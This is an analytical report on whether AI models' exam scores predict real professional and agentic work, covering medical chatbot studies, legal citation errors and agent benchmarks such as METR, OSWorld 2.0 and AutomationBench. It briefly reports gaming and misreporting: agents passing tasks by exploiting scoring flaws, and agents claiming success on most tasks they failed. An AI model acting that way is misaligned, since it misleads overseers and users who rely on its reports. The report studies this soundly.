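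An exam question about the same patient would mention the diabetes and the missed insulin, because nobody could answer it otherwise. So the examiner has already done part of the doctor's job, and it's a large part according to a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite. In 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the one they finally accepted.

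An exam question also has a correct answer that the examiners agreed in advance, while a doctor or lawyer often has several defensible options and may never find out which was best. A wrong exam answer harms nobody, and on most multiple-choice exams a dangerous mistake loses the same one mark as a harmless one. A candidate who isn't sure should therefore guess on those exams, whereas an unsure doctor may do better to order a test or ask a colleague.

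These omissions matter less for people, because a new doctor has also spent years seeing patients under supervision. A model that passes the exam has no record of supervised practice.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early case against using these exams as evidence in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023), partly because GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training, a problem known as contamination. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces that dated from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September, and its training data ended that month. OpenAI's own Codeforces score was sound because it used recent problems, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that OpenAI could have kept the other exams as free of contamination.

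They add that contamination can make scores misleading even if none of the exact questions were in the training data. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. Training on old exam questions can therefore raise a model's score on new ones more than it raises the model's usefulness.

Their main objection is that licensing exams, and the bar exam in particular, give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are hard to measure in a standardised test. As they put it, "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Subject knowledge is also what language models are best at.

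Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is now out of date. They suspected that GPT-4 could get by with shallow reasoning because it had seen so many similar questions, but that poorly describes models that prove new theorems. They also thought it misguided to compare professionals with chatbots, because the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals was "far-fetched", but such comparisons have since been informative. Their main objection still applies however good the models are, because an exam gives no direct evidence about a skill it doesn't test. Instead of exams, they asked for studies of people using AI in their work.

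### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the person who needs it. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks, with a different team.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain each one.

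The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as often as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. In each scenario, participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each person did up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group.

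The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved, and collected 60 answers per scenario. The table compares those results with what the models told participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full text | Named a relevant condition in conversation | Chose the right level of care, given the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
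| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did, which fits the "more than 40 percent" in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

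The models' advantage disappeared in two stages. With the full text, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation this fell to about 69%. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, which was more than half of the total loss.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant gave more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes: two focused on a single unimportant term in the message, and in one conversation a model gave both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

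Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words and got opposite advice. One was told to lie down in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o said to go to the emergency room (The New York Times, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026). A doctor would have asked how quickly the headache started.

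Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking at random.

Exam scores didn't predict these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and the models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't predict the results much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did.

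This is strong evidence against inferring usefulness from exam marks, but it has limits. The participants were following scripts and were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a script can convey, but may also be too frightened to type much. The models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them will get better results.

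### First contact with newer models

In a partial update, Hua and colleagues gave four scripted cases, including the vomiting patient, to three models on 28 July 2026. They chose the models to resemble the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each script opened with a vague, harmless-sounding message and revealed the danger later. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model offered home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply.

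The researchers then gave the models a short general instruction to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. None of the 12 first replies now began with home care, and 10 of the 12 conversations contained a summary, up from none. The instruction affected the timing of questions more reliably than their content, since only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start.

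With four cases and one run of each, the experiment can show that the problem still exists but not how common it is. Without the instruction, the models still objected eight of the nine times a patient mentioned an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep.

A larger study tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. According to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared the chatbot's 960 answers with the judgement of three doctors. Hua and colleagues report that in more than half of the emergencies, it recommended an evaluation within a day or two rather than a trip to the emergency department. In borderline cases its advice often became less urgent if a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms. However, the chatbot had to choose one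 of four levels of urgency and could not ask questions, so the study resembled an exam, and its results may not match ordinary use.

### Models compared with doctors

Other studies are much more favourable. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models, from late 2024, against several groups of doctors. The preprint called the performance "superhuman", but the published title omits that word.

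One test used 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The early version of o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Memorised answers probably don't explain this, because the model did nearly as well on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%, compared with 79.8% for earlier ones).

The test closest to real work used the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. o1 and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, using only the text in the record at that time. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which a model had written. The table shows the share of cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

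| Point in the stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the record contained the least information. This counts against the view that models succeed only when someone has already organized the facts for them. A study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham seems to point the other way. It found models consistently worse at listing the possible diagnoses than at naming the final one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But its researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which is o1's main strength. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because o1 did worse with less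 information too, and its lead was larger only because the doctors' scores fell further.

Even so, a nurse had already talked to the patient and written down what seemed important, and both doctors worked without seeing the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, with no real-time decisions or management of patients. According to the paper, emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with who needs treatment first and who can go home. Peter Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might name the right diagnosis and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

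Brodeur also helped lead a study in which the model did talk to patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 people with appointments at a Boston clinic chatted by text with AMIE, a Google system designed to take a medical history. AMIE keeps a running summary of the information it has and what is missing, and chooses its next question based on the gaps. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one.

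Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Without knowing which plans were AMIE's, doctors rated its plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective.

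The comparison between AMIE and the clinicians was uneven. The clinicians could examine the patient, which AMIE could not, and they had received AMIE's conversation and list before the appointment. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

AMIE's 90% can be compared with the 66% to 73% of conversations in which Bean and colleagues' models named a relevant condition, because both figures measure what the system told the patient. The comparison is rough because the cases were different, but it suggests that a system built to ask questions can recover much of what patients leave out. We don't know whether AMIE's patients would have chosen the right diagnosis from the list on their own, because they were about to see a clinician and didn't have to.

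### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on whether patients benefit comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's typed notes to GPT-4o during the visit. The tool then displays a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer must read a red alert before continuing.

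*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a first study of 39,849 visits, found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors. They made about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Penda and some for OpenAI.

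*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of the tool. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups of officers worked at different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for this and for differences between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

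Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when the officers had AI Consult. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with a whooshing heartbeat, whom she would have sent home on any other day. GPT-4o could double-check her work only because she had listened to the child's chest. After that check, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

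It is hard for better decisions to measurably improve patients' health when most patients recover anyway. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, even a perfect tool could help only one patient in 50, and some of those failures are beyond any clinician's control. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

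The officers also ignored much of the advice. Reviewers of 1,000 red alerts judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

### Law

GPT-4 did worse on the bar exam's essays than on its multiple-choice questions. Martínez, who re-examined the result, says in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that essays are closer to what lawyers do every day. The article adds that the Uniform Bar Exam isn't based on the law of any particular place, while a client's problem usually depends on local law.

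The exam also doesn't test citation. Candidates can explain a rule without naming the case it comes from, but a lawyer who files a legal argument has to cite real decisions. Models have often made up cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting filing cited six court decisions that did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers involved and their firm $5,000. Courts in many countries have since found invented cases in other filings.

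Language models are prone to inventing citations because case names and numbers follow a regular pattern, so a false citation can be as probable a string of text as a true one. Connecting a model to a database of real cases reduces the problem, but in 2024 Stanford researchers found that commercial legal research tools built this way still gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between about a sixth and a third of their test questions.

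Tests against practising lawyers have had mixed results. In early 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave legal AI products and a group of lawyers the same tasks. The best products beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents, but the lawyers did better at marking up changes to a contract. Current models are probably better at both. No trial in law has yet followed real clients to see whether AI changed their outcomes, as the Penda trial did with patients.

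### Why good scores don't carry over fully

The false citations in *Mata* had several causes. ChatGPT could not reliably produce real cases, the lawyer didn't look them up, and he was responsible for vouching for the filing whatever tool he used. The same causes explain most of the gap between passing exams and doing the job in medicine: the model lacks a skill, people use it badly, or the job includes duties that no exam tests. Better models have reduced some of these causes much more than others.

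Models have improved most in skill, at least on written cases. On 70 of the journal cases, GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it 73% of the time, and an early version of o1 did so 89% of the time. On five cases about how to treat a patient, the median score rose from 42% for GPT-4 to 89% for o1, while doctors using their usual reference materials scored 34%.

Models have made less clear progress in judging how urgent a problem is. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025) tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. In the *Science* paper, o1 was also not significantly better than GPT-4 or doctors at listing the dangerous conditions a doctor must not miss.

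Doctors, like patients, can use the models poorly. On six diagnostic cases in the *Science* paper, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without it. Doctors used it well on the treatment cases, where they scored 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

A better model won't necessarily fix this, since the Penda officers disregarded advice that was already good. Changes to the system around the model seem to help more. AMIE's designers made it ask questions before giving an opinion, and a few lines of instruction changed the first replies in Hua and colleagues' test. Even a model that did the whole job without a doctor or lawyer would still have to get the facts from a patient or client who doesn't know which ones matter.

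Advances in language models have helped least with the duties that medical exams don't test, such as listening to an infant's chest, knowing which treatment a patient can afford, and taking responsibility if the treatment goes wrong. Being unable to examine patients counts against a model under OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI, but not under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers only mental abilities.

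## From answering questions to finishing long tasks

Exam questions are short and mostly independent, so a candidate who gets one wrong can still get full marks for the next. In most paid work, later steps depend on earlier ones. If a bookkeeper enters one invoice in the wrong currency, every total that includes it will be wrong. This is one reason a model can score above 90% on an exam and still fail most long tasks.

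To give a language model a long task, developers set it up as an agent. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or running a piece of code, receives the result and chooses again, until it marks the task as finished. A harness is the software that passes actions and results between the model and the computer. It affects what information the model receives and keeps, and which actions it can take, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses.

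### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing n steps is:

P(success) = p^n

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and must get every step right, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 300-step task about 5% of the time. The same reliability on 100 separate exam questions would earn a mark of about 99%. At 90% per step, which would be a good exam mark, the agent would finish the 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts.

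Small improvements in reliability therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, although the same improvement would add less than one mark on a 100-question exam.

The formula assumes that nobody notices a mistake. If the agent catches and fixes a share c of its mistakes, its chance of success becomes:

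P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n

The table shows the effect when p is 0.99.

| Share of mistakes fixed | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| Half | 61% | 22% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% |

Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent fixes 90% of its mistakes but wrongly changes one correct step in 200, its chance of finishing 100 steps falls from 90% to 55%.

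Another way to recover is to start again. An agent with a 37% chance of success will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 90% of the time. This helps only if there is a reliable way to tell which attempt worked. Programmers can often run automatic tests on their code, but there is no such test for a sales presentation. Starting again also doesn't undo mistakes such as emailing the wrong customer.

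### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tests include over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them.

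METR then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, and β is how sharply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because its chance of success is one half when t equals h. If β were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

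A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human experts, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular 12-hour task can be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would therefore have helped with only some of the tasks it failed, a smaller gain than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

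In METR's original study, published in March 2025, the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a calculation error. In METR's current fit, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a margin of error from 104 to 158 days.

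The test now has too few long tasks to measure the longest horizons well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Agents also sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes. The longest horizons are therefore rough estimates, but this kind of error is much too small to explain the increase since 2025.

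### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other tests compare an agent's finished work with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine industries. Experienced professionals based the tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, on their own work and produced a finished example of each. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's version with the human one without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties.

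When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, GPT-5 scored 38.8% and GPT-4o scored 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By spring 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Taken alone, that score could suggest GPT-5.5 was ready to do most office jobs.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives a very different impression. It contains 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share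 of projects that pass.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index because AI was progressing rapidly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it remained unclear how much work it could automate. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results, from July 2026, as 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% is equivalent to going from about six projects in 240 to about 38.

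Some of this rise comes from a better set-up. The first agents had $30 to spend on each project. The July agents had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They also worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found that the second agent improved the results, because agents rarely looked critically at their own work. This critic does some of the checking that raises c in the formula above.

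GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of GDPval comparisons but in only 6% of Remote Labor Index projects. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models are good at. Remote Labor Index projects often require a 3D model or a video, which the agent has to make with specialised software. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model it should have used to produce the picture was crude and misshapen.

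The index also casts doubt on how far METR's method applies outside software. Agents did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled musician but was too hard for the agents, while the agents took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. Compounding errors can't fully explain failures on a test like this, because an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail even a short project.

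### Tests of computer use

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can complete long tasks on an ordinary computer. One of its 108 tasks is to claim expenses. The agent has to read the company's instructions, find receipts in an inbox and charges in a bank account, and get an employee's details from an old report. Halfway through, a new email changes what the agent should claim. Some of the evidence conflicts, so the agent should ask the user before submitting.

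XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible. The marking program checks an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The full completion score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score gives credit for the checkpoints it passes.

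At launch in June 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld. The agents were good at individual actions but forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their results. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

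Those launch scores are out of date. By December 2026, Claude Opus 5 had fully completed 44.3% of tasks, with a partial score of 77.7%, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, because an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 77.7% would fully complete only about one task in a thousand.

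In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score on a subset of tasks that work without internet access, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6% for full completion. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same subset. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, well under the human median for the full test.

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests AI agents on office work that involves several programs. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an agent has to record a deal that a company has just closed with Meridian Corp, work out its value in dollars and notify the right team. The customer database contains three companies whose names start with "Meridian", the spreadsheet has both an old and a current exchange rate, and the rule about whom to notify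 is in an email that the instruction doesn't mention. The agent can't ask questions, and it passes only if every record and message is correct at the end. The leaderboard has no human score for comparison.

Claude Opus 4.7 led in April 2026 with 9.9%, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*. GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September. By early December, the best scores in the six business areas ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in both marketing and operations, and Google's Gemini 4 models led in five of them. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, which uses a looser rule that gives partial credit, reports 79.3% for the best model.

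Agents often report success on these tasks when they have failed. In one analysis by Zapier, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) found a similar problem in a much easier test. The best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading the screen, and usually still reported the work as done. Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) graded agents on the intermediate goals of over 300 computer tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

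The table shows how far the leading score on each measure has risen since launch.

| Measure | Best score at launch | Newest leading score |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes (March 2025) | about 12 hours (February 2026), with later models near or beyond the limit of the test |
| GDPval, wins or ties | 47.6% (September 2025) | 84.9% (spring 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
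| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 20.6% (June 2026) | 44.3% (December 2026) |
| AutomationBench, full completion | 9.9% (April 2026) | 43% to 68%, depending on the business area (December 2026) |

### Whether exam scores predicted these results

GPT-4o did very well on the SAT but matched or beat professionals on only 12.4% of GDPval comparisons, so a high exam score didn't guarantee good practical work. Models with higher exam scores may still do better work than models with lower ones.

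OpenAI published results for five recent models on two tests of academic questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and on AutomationBench.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | not given | 18.1% |
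| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 17.4% |

The correlation between GPQA Diamond and AutomationBench scores in this table is 0.70, but it falls to 0.11 without GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest of the four scores on Humanity's Last Exam, although it is the best at the office tasks. Fable 5.1's AutomationBench score also includes work by Claude Opus 5, which took over about 40% of the tasks after Fable's safety filter refused a step.

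Figures collected by CodingFleet, a software blog, show a larger mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, at 94.3% and 94.5%. On a version of GDPval that rates models by comparing their work in pairs, Gemini had 1314 points and Fable 5 had 1932. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Fable 5's work would win about 97% of direct comparisons with Gemini's.

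These comparisons involve only four or five models, all with nearly the same GPQA scores. Exams look more useful across a wider range of ability. In their 2024 analysis of test scores, Ruan and colleagues also used ordinary tests to predict how well models would do as agents. They fitted a formula to weaker models and predicted GPT-4's performance quite accurately. Coding scores counted heavily in the formula. But those agent tests were much shorter than OSWorld 2.0 or a typical freelance project.

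In November 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns in a large collection of test results. Scores on different tests tended to rise together, as they usually do. The main pattern beyond that was that some models were good at agent tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision, while others had the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first type. This fits the later results, in which models with almost equal exam scores differ widely in practical work.

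The exams seem to work as a crude filter. A model that failed the SAT would almost certainly fail the expenses task in OSWorld 2.0 too, and the large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 showed up in exam scores as well as in GDPval. But once several models score above 90% on GPQA, the differences between their scores are too small to predict which will finish a long task. Developers may also have trained one model more heavily on computer use than another, which wouldn't show up in an exam of separate questions.

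### From test results to productivity

METR has also tested whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. In a trial in early 2025, it paid 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

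METR updated its findings in February 2026, after a second trial with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time (margin of error from 15% less to 9% more). METR doubted both figures because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks AI helped with most, the true benefit was larger. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but that its experiment could no longer measure how much.

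Effects on companies are harder to find. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and it was usually small. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before most of the agents described here existed.

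A weak effect on profit could mean that the models lack ability, but it has several other possible causes. One is that the work a model speeds up may be a small part of the job. If a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, decisions and waiting for approval, AI that makes the coding five times faster reduces the time for the week's work by only 24%.

High cost may also be a cause. At the launch of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and completed about one task in five, which comes to roughly $350 per completed task. A company could pay most people less than that for 1.6 hours of work. On AutomationBench, by contrast, a Gemini 4 Argon attempt costs less than a dollar at its promotional price.

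Someone also has to check the result, particularly when agents report success on work that is wrong. Suppose that a job takes a person t hours, checking the agent's version takes v hours, and the person has to redo the whole job if the agent failed. Delegating takes v + (1 − p)t hours on average, where p is now the agent's chance of completing the job. This saves time only if:

p > v/t

The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%. At that rate, delegating would save time only if checking the work took less than about a sixth of the time needed to do the job. Improvements in ability can therefore make no difference to a company until the success rate is high enough for delegating to save time, at which point a small improvement can make a large difference. Checking is more expensive when a doctor or lawyer has to sign off the work, because they remain liable for it.

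Agents may also fail because they lack information that an employee would have. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knows the project would be faster. This may partly explain why AI slowed down the developers in the first trial, who knew their own code very well. A company can supply some of the missing information by giving the agent access to its documents and past conversations, but that takes time and raises questions about privacy and security.

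Slow adoption by itself is therefore weak evidence that models lack ability, but the tests do show real gaps. Reluctant managers and old computer systems don't affect results on the Remote Labor Index, yet in July 2026 the best agent failed 84% of the index's projects.

### How closely the tests resemble a job

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, accept that AI will become more useful as scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise. But they argue that high scores don't prove AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing, written it down and collected the files, which is often a large part of a professional's work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that required talking to the client.

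METR makes the same point about its own tests. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a small set of real programming tasks, but none of its code was good enough to accept without further work. A time horizon measured with automatic tests therefore probably overstates how much finished work an agent can deliver.

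The objection was stronger when agents could manage only short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is longer than a working day, and stronger models have come out since, so leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone still has to define these tasks, but many programmers also spend much of their time on work that someone else has defined. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an executive at the software company Cognition says that earlier agents lost track within about an hour, while the company now leaves Claude Fable 5 working overnight. This is a customer's account on the seller's website, but METR's measurements show the same trend.

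Researchers have also made the tests messier, and scores on the messier tests have risen quickly. OSWorld 2.0 includes conflicting records, messages that arrive during the task and a simulated user the agent may need to question, yet the share of tasks that agents fully completed still more than doubled in about six months. The objection remains strong against the claim that an agent could hold a job for a year, because none of these tests lasts that long or requires the agent to decide what work is worth doing.

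## Uneven abilities, easy failures and learning something new

People who pass hard exams can almost always do easier things too, such as counting the cups in a photograph or remembering next week what they learned today. Language models far outperform people on some tasks but do worse than people on others that people find easy. The argument from exams requires a model's ability to be general, so its weakest abilities matter as much as its strongest.

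### Wechsler scores

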